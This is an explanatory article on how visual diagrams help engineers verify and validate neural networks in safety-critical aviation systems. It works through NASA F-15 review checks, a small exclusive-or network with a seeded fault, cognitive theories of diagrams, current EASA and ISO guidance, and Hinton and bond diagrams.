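# Using visualisation to verify and validate neural networks

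## What a reviewer has to understand about a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only slightly from instructions that a programmer wrote. Visualising a network means drawing those numbers, or their effects, so that a person can judge by eye what the network does. Engineers who check safety-critical systems, here called reviewers, urgently need such drawings. They must decide whether a system that contains a network is fit for service, and many of them have never trained one.

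### Verification and validation

The reviewer has to both verify and validate the system. Verification means checking that the developers built it to its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. Suppose a specification requires an alarm to sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. If the alarm sounds at 500 feet, the system passes verification. But if pilots need the warning at 1,000 feet to act on it, the system fails validation, and checking it against the specification would not reveal the problem.

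*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) summarises verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. The current engineering standard, from IEEE (2025), requires reviewers to determine whether the products of each development activity conform to that activity's requirements, and whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. Reviewers can do this through reading, analysis and testing.

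A reviewer can check much of ordinary software by reading it. The alarm's source code has a line that compares the altitude with 500 and checks the gear switch. A reviewer new to the program can find that line and notice if somebody typed 50. Requirement tracing makes the reading systematic. The team keeps a table that links every requirement to a part of the design, to lines of code and to tests. The links also run backwards, so a reviewer can pick any line and look up which requirement it serves. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires tracing in both directions. Reading and tracing work because a person wrote each line for a reason, in a notation other people can read.

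If a trained network does the alarm's job, the source code shrinks to a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies a fixed curve. The same loop could be used to recognise handwriting. Mackall and colleagues recommend ordinary code testing for this loop, but note that code verification checks the network's software and does not cover its training. A reviewer can find no fault in the loop and still not know when the alarm will sound. The number 500 may not appear anywhere. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly one unit of the network influences another.

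Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements, but they cannot directly trace the low-level design that a machine develops, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard for machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage, a standard measure of test quality, is also uninformative for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software record the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no test has run may hide a fault. In a network, every unit takes part in every calculation to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

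A trained network whose weights no longer change performs fixed arithmetic, so it repeats its outputs as reliably as any other program. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites a European aviation report for the view that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", but it goes too far when it also argues that a trained network violates the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. Bezzecchi and colleagues more accurately say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but that the logic behind them derives from correlations in data and no person wrote it down as a requirement. A reviewer can therefore repeat a test as often as they like, but they lack the kind of reason a line of code gives for expecting a particular output from an input they did not test.

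### Units, weights and training

Each unit in a network does one small calculation. It takes a list of incoming values, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve. For a unit with two inputs:

z = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + bias

activation = s(z)

The activation is the value the unit takes for a particular input. The curve s, the activation function, is often the sigmoid:

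s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function s(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. It flattens quickly away from the middle, so s(10) is 0.99995 and s(−10) is 0.00005. A unit with large weights therefore acts almost like a switch, and the bias determines the input at which it switches. A network that NASA engineers trained for flight control used the hyperbolic tangent, which has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1.

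Weights and activations are easy to confuse in a drawing because both are numbers attached to parts of a network. Once a network is trained, its weights and biases stay fixed, while its activations change with every input.

Designers arrange units in layers, with the inputs first, one or more layers of hidden units next, and the outputs last. In a feedforward network, values pass in one direction only, so the output depends only on the present input. A specification normally covers the inputs and outputs but not the hidden units, where a fault may lie.

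Training sets the weights. In supervised training, engineers collect a training set of inputs, together with the output they want for each. The network typically starts with random weights and produces nonsense. A program then measures the error, commonly the mean squared error, which is the average over the training set of the squared difference between the network's output and the wanted output. It works out which direction of change in each weight and bias would lower the error, moves them all a little way in that direction, and repeats the process. This method is called gradient descent, and Mackall and colleagues compare it to a skier who always takes the steepest way down. Steps that are too small make training slow, while steps that are too large make it overshoot the minimum repeatedly. Training may also settle in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at all nearby points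 but higher than the lowest error possible. It stops when the error reaches a target or after a set number of rounds.

Requirements affect training only through the choice of examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network. If the specification covers landings with the flaps jammed but the training set contains none, training does not adjust the weights towards the right behaviour in that case. The omission will not show up in the error either, because the program computes the error from the same examples. Even if the set includes such landings, a low average error can hide failures on them. If the network gets 990 of 1,000 examples exactly right and is wrong by a full unit on the other ten, the mean squared error is only 0.01, but all ten failures may be landings. Mackall and colleagues warn that a low mean squared error does not show that the network has learned adequately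 over the whole range of conditions.

The usual way to check a trained network is to test it on data held back from training. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, accept that this is enough for most networks but not for safety-critical and mission-critical ones. According to Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, it works only if conditions in operation do not differ from those in training. Test data from the same source as the training data will usually have the same gaps. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems, adds that some systems become unstable when their input deviates slightly. For such a system, passing a test on one input is weak evidence that it will handle similar inputs correctly.

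### Networks that keep learning

The networks described so far have fixed weights by the time a reviewer examines them. A network whose weights are fixed before it goes into use is called a pre-trained network. An online-learning network keeps changing its weights while it is in use.

Online learning lets a network adapt when the system it controls changes. The control system that Darrah and colleagues studied, which NASA flew on a modified F-15, combined a pre-trained network with an online-learning one. The pre-trained network supplied a baseline estimate of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The online-learning network adjusted that estimate in flight, so that the system could cope if, say, an actuator failed and the aircraft's behaviour no longer matched the training data.

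In this network, a unit's weights are its position in the space of possible inputs. When an input v arrives, the network finds the unit whose position w is nearest and shifts it by ε(v − w), where ε is a small fixed fraction. With w = 2, v = 3 and ε = 0.1, the unit moves to 2.1. Its neighbours also shift, using their own fraction. The network can also add units as it runs. Darrah and colleagues warn that this freedom can lead to poor or even erroneous solutions.

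A reviewer can establish that an online-learning network behaved acceptably with the weights it had when it was tested, but those weights change as the network keeps learning. Taylor and colleagues observe that the network may change for better or for worse. The reviewer therefore has to judge the process of change as well as its current result, whereas traditional assurance methods assume that software stays as it was on delivery. With a pre-trained network, by contrast, engineers can compute the outputs they expect and check that the network's actual outputs match them within a margin of error.

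Regulators have mostly postponed the harder case of networks that keep learning after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will initially approve only learned AI. The first issue of the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE likewise covers only supervised learning that takes place before deployment.

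### The cognitive gap

A reviewer has to judge, for example, whether the controller will ever command full rudder at high speed, but the reviewer receives a file of numbers in which the 212th is −3.82. The cognitive gap is the difference between what a reviewer must judge about a network and what the reviewer can understand of it.

In the 2006 chapter "Neural Network Visualization Techniques", Marjorie Darrah observed that people who verify and validate systems containing neural networks may know little or nothing about how a network works. Darrah argued that visualisation can help them understand a network by showing the relationships within it and how those relationships evolve. It can take the form of two-dimensional diagrams, three-dimensional plots or three-dimensional simulations. Darrah also considered visually comparing networks, in their structure and in how they adapt, to be in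 itself a verification and validation activity that helps to assess the limitations of a proposed design.

A picture plausibly improves a reviewer's understanding of a neural network. The claim that better understanding leads to better verdicts needs further argument, because a clear picture of the wrong thing could leave a reviewer confident but mistaken.

Part of the gap comes from how the work is organised. NASA set up its Independent Verification and Validation Program in 1993, on the recommendations of the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. Independence means that the people who check the software are not the people who wrote it, which guards against developers overlooking their own mistakes. With a neural network, it also means that the reviewer has not watched the network train and lacks the developers' feel for its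 quirks.

The facility contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, also in Fairmont, to find out how to verify and validate adaptive systems. Darrah and Brian Taylor both worked at the institute. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2006) presented the first results and includes Darrah's chapter. Other chapters cover risk and hazard analysis, stability, rule extraction and automated test generation, so the project treated visualisation as one method among several. A fuller guide by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah followed in 2007.

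Rule extraction addresses the same gap with words instead of pictures. Darrah and colleagues turned a trained network into a set of readable if-then statements. On a standard data set of iris flowers, the rules agreed with the network 82% of the time, so a reviewer relying on them would have been wrong about the network for nearly one flower in five. They could have drawn the boundaries of the rules more exactly, but feared that the result would be no easier to understand than the weights. Visualisation involves the same trade-off between accuracy and legibility.

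Taylor's volume opened with the statement that no standards existed for verifying and validating systems based on neural networks. That is no longer quite true. ISO/IEC published an overview of testing AI systems in November 2025, although its companion document on verification and validation was still a final draft in ISO/IEC's 2026 listing. In aviation, EUROCAE's WG-114 page lists the machine-learning standard as a draft, targeted for publication on 31 December 2026. One reason the committee's 2025 slides give for needing a new standard is that humans cannot directly understand the complex design of a machine-learning model, which is the problem Darrah raised nearly twenty years earlier.

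### A network of nine numbers

The gap opens up even in a network small enough to work by hand. Take two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The specification requires an output of 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and an output of 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Two hidden units and one output unit suffice:

h1 = s(20a + 20b − 10)

h2 = s(−20a − 20b + 30)

y = s(20h1 + 20h2 − 30)

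For a = 0 and b = 1, the total going into h1 is 20 − 10 = 10, and s(10) = 0.99995. The total going into h2 is −20 + 30 = 10, which gives 0.99995 again. The output unit then receives 20 × 0.99995 + 20 × 0.99995 − 30, or about 9.998, and y comes to 0.99995. The other rows go the same way:

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | y | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 1.00000 | 1.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 |
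| 0 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 1.99991 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 1.99991 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00000 | 0.00005 | 1.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 |

A reader can work out from the table what each unit does. Unit h1 is on when at least one input is 1, and unit h2 is on unless both inputs are 1. The output is on only when both hidden units are on, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

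The network passes verification because its outputs match all four rows of its specification. Validation depends on where it will be used. Suppose a and b come from two worn sensors, and each reads 0.7 when it should read 1, a case the specification doesn't cover. Then h1 is almost exactly 1, h2 is s(2) = 0.88, and y is 0.9995, so the output indicates that exactly one sensor is on when both are.

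Now change one number. Let the bias of h2 be 10 where it was 30:

h2 = s(−20a − 20b + 10)

The total going into h2 is now the negative of the total going into h1. The sigmoid satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z), which follows from multiplying the top and bottom of 1/(1 + exp(z)) by exp(−z). So h2 = 1 − h1, and the two hidden activations add up to 1 for any a and b. The output unit therefore always receives 20 − 30 = −10, and y is always s(−10), about 0.00005.

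| a | b | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | y | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00000 | 0.00000 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The hidden units still respond to the input, and quite vigorously. The output has stopped depending on it.

Further training would hardly help. In the two rows that fail, the output unit and both hidden units are on the flat ends of their curves, where a small change in a weight barely changes their output. Each step of gradient descent on the mean squared error, with a step size of 1, would raise the wrong bias by about 0.00000004 and change each of the other eight numbers by at most about 0.00005. The error would stay at about 0.5, and training would appear to have converged. This network would pass if training stopped after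 a fixed number of rounds, but not if training had to reach a target error first.

A reviewer given only the nine numbers would find it hard to notice the fault. The sound network is 20, 20, −10, −20, −20, 30, 20, 20, −30, and the faulty one is 20, 20, −10, −20, −20, 10, 20, 20, −30. They differ only in the sixth number, and nothing about a 10 there looks wrong. If anything, the faulty list looks more regular, since its second group of three is the first with its signs reversed. The source code is identical in both cases, and one test gives full coverage of either.

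Comparing the list with that of a network known to be good is no safer. Swapping the two hidden units of the sound network changes the list to −20, −20, 30, 20, 20, −10, 20, 20, −30. Six of the nine numbers are different but the network behaves exactly as before, whereas the fault that destroyed the function changed only one number.

Testing catches the fault only if the reviewer tries one of the two rows, out of four, that the network gets wrong. Here the reviewer can try all four, but a network with twenty yes-or-no inputs has more than a million combinations, and one that takes altitude and airspeed has too many to list in practice. After a failed test, the reviewer would also know that something is wrong among the weights, but not where.

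The fault is that h2 falls by exactly as much as h1 rises, for every input. No single number in the list is wrong by itself, so a reviewer would have to look at the two units together to catch it. In a network with two hidden units, a reviewer who remembered that s(−z) = 1 − s(z) could find the fault by algebra, but in a network with two hundred, a cancellation of this kind could be spread over dozens of units.

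## Deciding what the reviewer needs to see

A plot of h1 + h2 would immediately reveal the fault in the nine-number network, but a reviewer would only think to draw it after guessing what was wrong. Engineers could draw thousands of other things, most of which wouldn't help anyone make a decision. It is better to start from the list of checks the reviewer has to sign off, because each check contains a question about the network that determines which quantity the reviewer needs to see.

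### From checks to views

Mackall and colleagues drew up such a list in 2002 for the networks in NASA's F-15. Much of it covers contracts, documents and ordinary code, but the seven checks in this table are about the networks themselves. The other columns show one way to turn each check into something a reviewer can ask for.

| Check | Question | Quantity that answers it | View |
|---|---|---|---|
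| Topology | Does the layout match the design, and is there enough training data for its weights? | Numbers of layers, units, weights and training examples | Layer diagram with the counts beside it |
| Fixed weights after loading | Are the weights in the aircraft the ones that training produced? | Difference between the two files, weight by weight | None: a program compares the files |
| Training progress | Did the error fall steadily, stall or grow? | Error and step size in each round | Curve against training round |
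| Stopping criteria | Had the network learned its task when training stopped? | Outputs and wanted outputs | Both on the same axes |
| Output ranges | Does any output leave its permitted range, and where? | Extreme outputs, largest errors and the inputs that cause them | Table of extremes, with a map of where they occur |
| Unexpected jumps between data points | Does the output change smoothly between training points? | Output at closely spaced inputs | Curve or surface |
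| Time to adapt | How long does an online-learning network take to settle after a change? | Error against time since the change | Trace over time, with the limit marked |

Some of these checks need hardly any drawing. Topology means the layout of a network, and a diagram shows whether that layout matches the design. It does not show whether the network has too many weights for its training data, which can make it accurate on the training examples and poor on new ones. Mackall and colleagues give a rule of thumb for this:

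number of training examples = number of weights / permitted error

A permitted error of 1% therefore requires 100 examples per weight. The smallest training sets in the F-15 project had about 500 records, and the specification allowed an average error of 5%, so by this rule they could support 500 × 0.05 = 25 weights. In a network with three inputs, one hidden layer and one output, each hidden unit uses four weights (not counting its bias), so a reviewer can work out on paper that the data would support six hidden units.

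A program should check that the weights were loaded correctly. The F-15 project reused a pre-trained network from earlier work, so somebody had to copy its weights into a new system. Comparing the files would show exactly whether the two sets of weights are identical. In a picture of several thousand weights, one wrong number would be easy to miss because it would only slightly change the shade of one small square.

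A picture helps far more with the stopping criteria. Engineers may stop training at an error target, after a fixed number of rounds, or when further rounds bring almost no improvement. Mackall and colleagues describe a training run for the F-15 in which the software followed its default rule and stopped once the summed squared error fell below 0.001. It reported success after only 100 rounds, but the network had not learned the task. The desired outputs were so small that even a useless network made a small error.

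Their sample of the training data shows how easily this can happen. The wanted outputs in its fifteen rows are values of an aerodynamic coefficient, all between −0.0071 and 0.0073. A network that output zero for every row would have a summed squared error of about 0.00022, well below the threshold, so a reviewer who saw only the error would have no reason to object. A plot of outputs and wanted outputs on the same axes, scaled to fit the data, would show a flat line running through points that rise and fall.

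The reviewer also needs a picture to see jumps between data points, because test data can miss them. In the same sample, at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the training set has rows for sideslip angles of 5 and 7.5 degrees, with wanted outputs of 0.00093 and −0.001758. (Sideslip is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air, seen from above.) The test set has a row exactly halfway between them, at 6.25 degrees, and its wanted output of −0.000415 is their average to within rounding. Nearly all the other sample test points follow the same pattern. This test would catch a spike in the network's output at 6.25 degrees but miss a narrow one at 5.5 degrees. A curve drawn at every tenth of a degree would show either spike. Mackall and colleagues recommend looking along the entire boundary and not only at corners and midpoints, though they hardly do so in their sample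 test data.

To check output ranges, the reviewer needs to see how large the largest error is and where it occurs in the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The F-15 specification allowed a maximum error of about 15% of each coefficient's range, and a table is the best way to see whether the largest error is 14.8% or 15.2%. A map shows where that error occurs, which matters because an error of 14.8% at cruising speed is more worrying than the same error in conditions the aircraft rarely flies in. The reviewer should also find out whether the software clips outputs, which means replacing any value above a limit with the limit itself. Clipped outputs stay within the permitted range however badly the network performs, so the reviewer also needs to see the values from before clipping.

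Time to adapt applies only to online-learning networks. Mackall and colleagues concentrate on pre-trained ones and say little about it, beyond suggesting that requirements could limit the time or the number of cycles. Two networks may both settle within two seconds of an actuator failure, one smoothly and the other after swinging well past the right value twice. A trace over time shows this difference, which a single adaptation time would hide.

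Several of these quantities, including the error and step size, exist only briefly during training and cannot be plotted afterwards unless someone records them. The reviewer therefore has to ask for these records before training begins. *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) suits this kind of planning because it arranges its recommendations by project process, from management and acquisition to operation and maintenance. The book supplements the 1998 edition of the IEEE standard. Before the recommendations, it discusses thirteen topics, including visualisation, training-set analysis, stability analysis and monitors for the system in use.

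### Why a picture can make a judgement easier

A plot contains no more information than the numbers behind it, and usually less, but it can still be easier to use. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon explained why in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They called two representations informationally equivalent if a person could construct either one from the other. Such representations are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other. A diagram and a written description can contain the same information even though one takes much more work to use.

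Larkin and Simon divided that work into search, recognition and inference. In one of their examples, the solver has to find the ratio of two weights in a puzzle with three pulleys. The written version scatters the facts about each rope over several sentences, so the solver keeps going back to look for the next fact, while the diagram shows everything that touches a rope beside it. Larkin and Simon modelled both versions as sets of if-then rules and found that the diagram greatly reduced search. In a second example, from geometry, a diagram also made patterns easier to recognise. Inference changed much less, because the solver applies the same rules to both versions, such as that a rope pulls equally at both ends. Their evidence came from these models, not from experiments with people.

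A weight file resembles the written puzzle. For a network with four inputs, forty hidden units and one output, the file might list each hidden unit's weights and bias in turn, then the output unit's. Numbers 56 to 60 would then determine how the twelfth hidden unit responds to the inputs, and number 212 how strongly that unit affects the output. To understand the unit, a reviewer would have to find these six numbers in a list of 241, whereas a diagram puts them next to the unit.

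Mike Scaife and Yvonne Rogers reviewed research on diagrams, animation and virtual reality in *External Cognition: How Do Graphical Representations Work?* (1996). They described three ways in which an external representation, meaning one outside the head, can help:

- It can take over part of the mental work, which they called computational offloading.
- It can put the same problem in a form that is easier to solve. Most people find 68 × 10 easier than LXVIII × X.
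- It can restrict the conclusions that a person might draw. If a reviewer sees a curve and a line that marks its upper limit, the curve either crosses the line or it doesn't.

Scaife and Rogers also objected to the common assumption that a more lifelike or more animated display must be better, and found little evidence for it. Their objection applies to Darrah's suggestion of three-dimensional plots and simulations, which need a better justification than looking realistic.

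Iris Vessey's *Cognitive Fit* (1991) helps to determine when a reviewer should have a table instead of a graph. Experiments comparing the two had produced contradictory results, and Vessey argued that this was because the experimenters had set different kinds of task. People work faster and more accurately when the display matches the task. Tables suit symbolic tasks, which require particular values, and graphs suit spatial tasks, which require a person to see relationships among values. Vessey tested the theory against published experiments and found that it explained their results well, mostly for fairly simple tasks.

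The F-15 sample data illustrates both kinds. A reviewer who needs the coefficient at an angle of attack of −4 degrees and a sideslip of 10 degrees can read −0.004445 from the table, but only "a bit below −0.004" from a graph. To see whether the coefficient behaves the same way at both angles of attack in the sample, the reviewer would have to compare fifteen numbers in the table, with up to six decimal places. On a graph, the curve for −4 degrees rises slightly and then drops below zero, while the curve for −2 degrees climbs all the way.

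Of the seven NASA checks, comparing weight files and comparing any value with a fixed limit are purely symbolic tasks, while checking training progress, jumps and the course of adaptation is mainly spatial. Reviewers therefore need both tables for the symbolic checks and pictures for the spatial ones.

### What a picture cannot supply

Larkin and Simon also argued that diagrams help only people who know how to use them. A student who knows nothing about pulleys can trace every rope in the diagram and still not find the ratio. Similarly, plotting software can save the reviewer a lot of arithmetic by evaluating a network at 10,000 points and drawing the result, but the reviewer needs facts that are not in the plot to judge whether the resulting shape is healthy.

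A flat region in a plot can be a fault, as it was in the nine-number network, or it can be deliberate. The F-15 software replaced any altitude below 5,000 feet with 5,000 feet, and any speed above Mach 1.6 with Mach 1.6, before the inputs reached the pre-trained network. A plot of output against altitude is therefore flat from the ground up to 5,000 feet even when the network is sound. A reviewer needs to see the input limits to know this, and can then ask the more useful question of whether an answer meant for 5,000 feet is good enough at 1,000. The specification warns that the training data did not cover the landing configuration at all.

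Steep regions can mislead in the same way. Mackall and colleagues trained a small network, with two inputs and eight hidden units, on 656 points from a function with two smooth areas and a sharp transition between them. They compare the transition to the change from subsonic to supersonic flight. They then plotted the network's sensitivity, which is the change in output divided by a small change in input:

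sensitivity = (f(x + d) − f(x)) / d

The plot was low over the smooth areas and had a high ridge along the transition. A reviewer with no knowledge of aerodynamics might report the ridge as a fault, not realising that its absence would be a reason to worry. Mackall and colleagues expected the ridge but still advised analysing the region closely, because small errors in the input have large effects there.

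With training curves, the danger is that a failed run looks successful. Mackall and colleagues illustrate this with Rosenbrock's function, a standard test for programs that search for a minimum:

E = 100(y − x²)² + (1 − x)²

The error E has its minimum of 0 at x = 1, y = 1, in a long curved valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. One search method followed the valley to the minimum in a few steps. Another took shorter and shorter steps until it stopped far from the minimum, and a third jumped away in the wrong direction.

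Suppose a search starts at x = −1, y = 2, where E is 104, and gets stuck at x = −1, y = 1, on the valley floor, where E is 4. The error has fallen by 96% and levelled off, as it does in a good run, but x is still 2 away from its correct value. A reviewer can recognise the failure from the error curve only if they know that a good run on this problem ends near 0.

### What to teach the reviewer first

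Reviewers therefore need some preparation before they see the network they will judge. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson observe that turning requirements into tests takes knowledge of both the application and the technology behind the model. Interpreting a picture may well take both kinds of knowledge too. Few reviewers have both, which may be why Mackall and colleagues want every project team to include neural-network experts as well as verification engineers who have tested safety-critical systems.

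The most direct way for the reviewer to prepare is to study reference pictures for each kind of view, some from networks known to be sound and some from networks with known faults. The three searches on Rosenbrock's function would be reasonable first examples for training progress. Engineers can produce many of the others with seeded faults, which are errors they put into a network on purpose. They might change the bias of one hidden unit, draw the output before and after, and label both pictures. For the nine-number network, the sound picture has two high outputs and two low ones, and the faulty picture has four identical low ones.

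The set should contain sound networks that look different from one another, because a reviewer who has seen only one may treat every departure from it as a fault. The nine-number network and its copy with the hidden units swapped are one example. Two training runs that start from different random weights can also produce networks that look different but work equally well. The set should also include unusual features that are not faults, such as the flat region below 5,000 feet and the ridge at the speed of sound.

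Reference pictures should also have the same scales as the pictures that the reviewer will judge. All fifteen coefficients in the F-15 sample would fit into less than 1% of the height of a plot that runs from −1 to 1, so a sound network and a dead one would look the same on those axes.

Reviewers also need to know how much error the surrounding system can tolerate. The F-15 test plan called for engineers to try three important coefficients at double and at half their values, and it required the aircraft to keep acceptable flying qualities in every case. If it does, a 10% bump in the curve for one of those coefficients is less urgent than it looks. Reviewers cannot learn this from the network, because it depends on the aircraft.

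If the developers prepare the reference set, a reviewer who learns from it what normal looks like may also learn to overlook problems the developers missed. Mackall and colleagues suggest that a project may need verification tools, such as a network simulator, that people independent of the primary developers build in parallel. The same arrangement would suit reference pictures, although it costs more and is less convenient than using the developers, who know the network best. Only trials with real reviewers can establish how much it improves their verdicts.

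### What current guidance asks for

European aviation guidance now asks for part of this preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It separates the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation from those that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need before and afterwards. For engineers, authorities and investigators, the applicant (the organisation that seeks approval) has three documents to prepare:

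- a list of the people who need to understand the system, with their roles, their responsibilities and the expertise that the applicant expects of them, including assumptions about their training and skills
- a description of what each group needs to have explained
- a record of the methods that will explain it

At a minimum, the explanations should help the reviewer connect the system's inputs to its outputs and detect remaining bias, and should support the case that the system has no unintended behaviour.

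The requirement to state people's expected expertise is the most useful part for a reviewer, because it makes the applicant put one side of the cognitive gap in writing. If the applicant assumes that the assessor can read a sensitivity plot and the assessor can't, both can find out early.

EASA gives less guidance on what to draw. It mentions several visual methods, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, but calls them illustrative because they apply particularly to networks that process images. A reviewer of the F-15's pre-trained network, which took eight numerical inputs, would find few of them useful. EASA also considers explanation impractical unless the applicant has first established confidence in the system's performance through its data, training and testing, so visualisations should supplement that evidence.

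This guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) still described it as proposed in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September. The accompanying regulation is also still only proposed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

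The September paper also suggests questions for authorities to settle with applicants at the start, including what expertise, documentation and test evidence the authority needs, what it can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. A reviewer could ask the same questions about each row of the table of checks.

Outside aviation, the closest equivalent is ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, the draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems. ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability in relation to a given human audience, so a plot that explains a network to its developers may fail to explain it to a reviewer. Its examples of evaluation methods include saliency maps and partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input varies. They also include explainability testing with users, which could check whether a picture works for the people who have to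 rely on it. The draft does not prescribe one approach for all systems. The July 2025 ballot draft went back to the committee that October, and ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026.

Ashmore and colleagues require that verification results be understandable to everyone who uses them, from model developers to regulators. Each result should include its assumptions and limitations, and each failure report should give engineers enough detail to fix the cause.

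Mackall and colleagues considered visual inspection of graphs an excellent way to verify network code, but noted that the usual tools for tracking requirements might be unable to number or store a graph as proof. They suggested keeping a copy of the viewing software with the file. The reviewer should also save the data behind each graph, its scales and the values of any inputs that were held fixed. For example, a surface of one output against altitude and speed may look smooth at zero sideslip but have a ridge at ten degrees, and a later assessor who has only the image cannot tell at which sideslip angle the reviewer approved the surface.

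## Drawing a small network and its training in two dimensions

A network with a few dozen weights fits on one page, so an engineer can draw every weight. Researchers invented most of the ways to do this in the 1980s and early 1990s, when many networks were that small. *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1992) surveyed them, and *Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) lists the five kinds of picture in that survey: Hinton diagrams, bond diagrams, hyperplane diagrams, trajectory diagrams and response-function plots. A response-function plot draws a unit's output against its inputs and usually needs a third dimension. The other four are flat and all start from the same weights, but the fault in the nine-number network is obvious in one of them and invisible in another.

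### Hinton diagrams

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, introduced the Hinton diagram in the 1980s as a tool for debugging weights, according to gghinton's *Why Hinton Diagrams?*, the guide to a plotting package. To draw one, an engineer makes a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each incoming weight, and puts a square in every cell. White squares are positive weights and black squares are negative ones, on a grey background. The area of a square is proportional to the size of the weight, so its side goes by the square root:

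side = √(size of weight / weight that fills a cell)

For the nine-number network, the biases can go in a third column. If a weight of 32 fills a cell, the squares have these sides:

| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | white, 0.79 | white, 0.79 | black, 0.56 |
| h2, sound network | black, 0.79 | black, 0.79 | white, 0.97 |
| h2, faulty network | black, 0.79 | black, 0.79 | white, 0.56 |
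| y | white, 0.79 | white, 0.79 | black, 0.97 |

The fault shrinks one square to a third of its area but leaves it white. A reviewer with both drawings would spot the difference at once. With only the faulty drawing, the one clue is that the rows for h1 and h2 have squares of the same sizes in opposite colours, which means h2 falls by as much as h1 rises. This pattern is much easier to see in the drawing than in a list of numbers, but it looks tidy, and only a reviewer who knows what it means would report it.

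Two drawings are comparable only if they have the same scale. Unless the engineer sets the scale, *Hinton diagrams*, an example script for the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rounds the largest weight up to the next power of two and uses that value as the weight that would fill a cell. If the largest weight rises from 30 to 33, the scale changes from 32 to 64 and a weight of 20 is drawn at half its previous area. The script also draws each row of the grid as a column. A three-by-three grid has the same shape either way, so a reviewer could mistake the weight from b to h1 for the weight from a to h2.

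Plotting packages usually offer a grid of colours instead of squares. gghinton recommends squares because people judge area more accurately than the strength of a colour. WPI's *Preliminary Research*, a project report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, criticises squares because people misjudge areas more than lengths. Both points fit the ranking that gghinton cites, which puts length above area and colour last. Readers can use squares to find the dominant weights, but not to tell 20 from 22. gghinton advises against squares when exact values matter or when the grid is larger than about 50 by 50.

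WPI's more serious objection is that a Hinton diagram leaves out the network's layout, so a reviewer can see what each unit receives but has trouble following how the units work together.

### Bond diagrams

Wejchert and Tesauro (1989) invented the bond diagram in *Neural Network Visualization* to put the weights back on the layout. Each unit is a circle whose area shows its threshold, the total that the weighted inputs must reach before the unit switches on. The threshold equals the bias with its sign reversed. Each connection is a triangle that starts at the sending unit and points towards the receiving one. The triangle's length shows the size of the weight, and its colour is red for positive weights and blue for negative ones.

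In the sound nine-number network, each input has a red triangle pointing at h1 and an equally long blue one pointing at h2, and both hidden units have red triangles pointing at the output. The threshold of h1 is 10 and that of h2 is −30, so the circle for h2 has three times the area. In the faulty network, the circle for h2 shrinks to the size of the one for h1, but the triangles, which dominate the picture, are the same in both networks. An area can't be negative, so thresholds of 10 and −10 look the same unless the software marks the sign in some other way.

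WPI points out that it is hard to compare a circle's area with a triangle's length, which a reader must do to see whether a unit switches on. QwikNet, a program that WPI reviewed, avoids the problem by drawing each bias as a connection from an extra unit, but this makes the picture more crowded.

Wejchert and Tesauro of IBM used the diagram to study networks learning yes-or-no functions. The first function was majority, where the output should be 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. The network for this function needed no hidden units. Its weights started small and random and ended all positive and nearly equal, with a large circle at the output. A reviewer can check such a picture by arithmetic. With five inputs and weights of 10, two active inputs add to 20 and three add to 30, so the threshold has to lie between 20 and 30.

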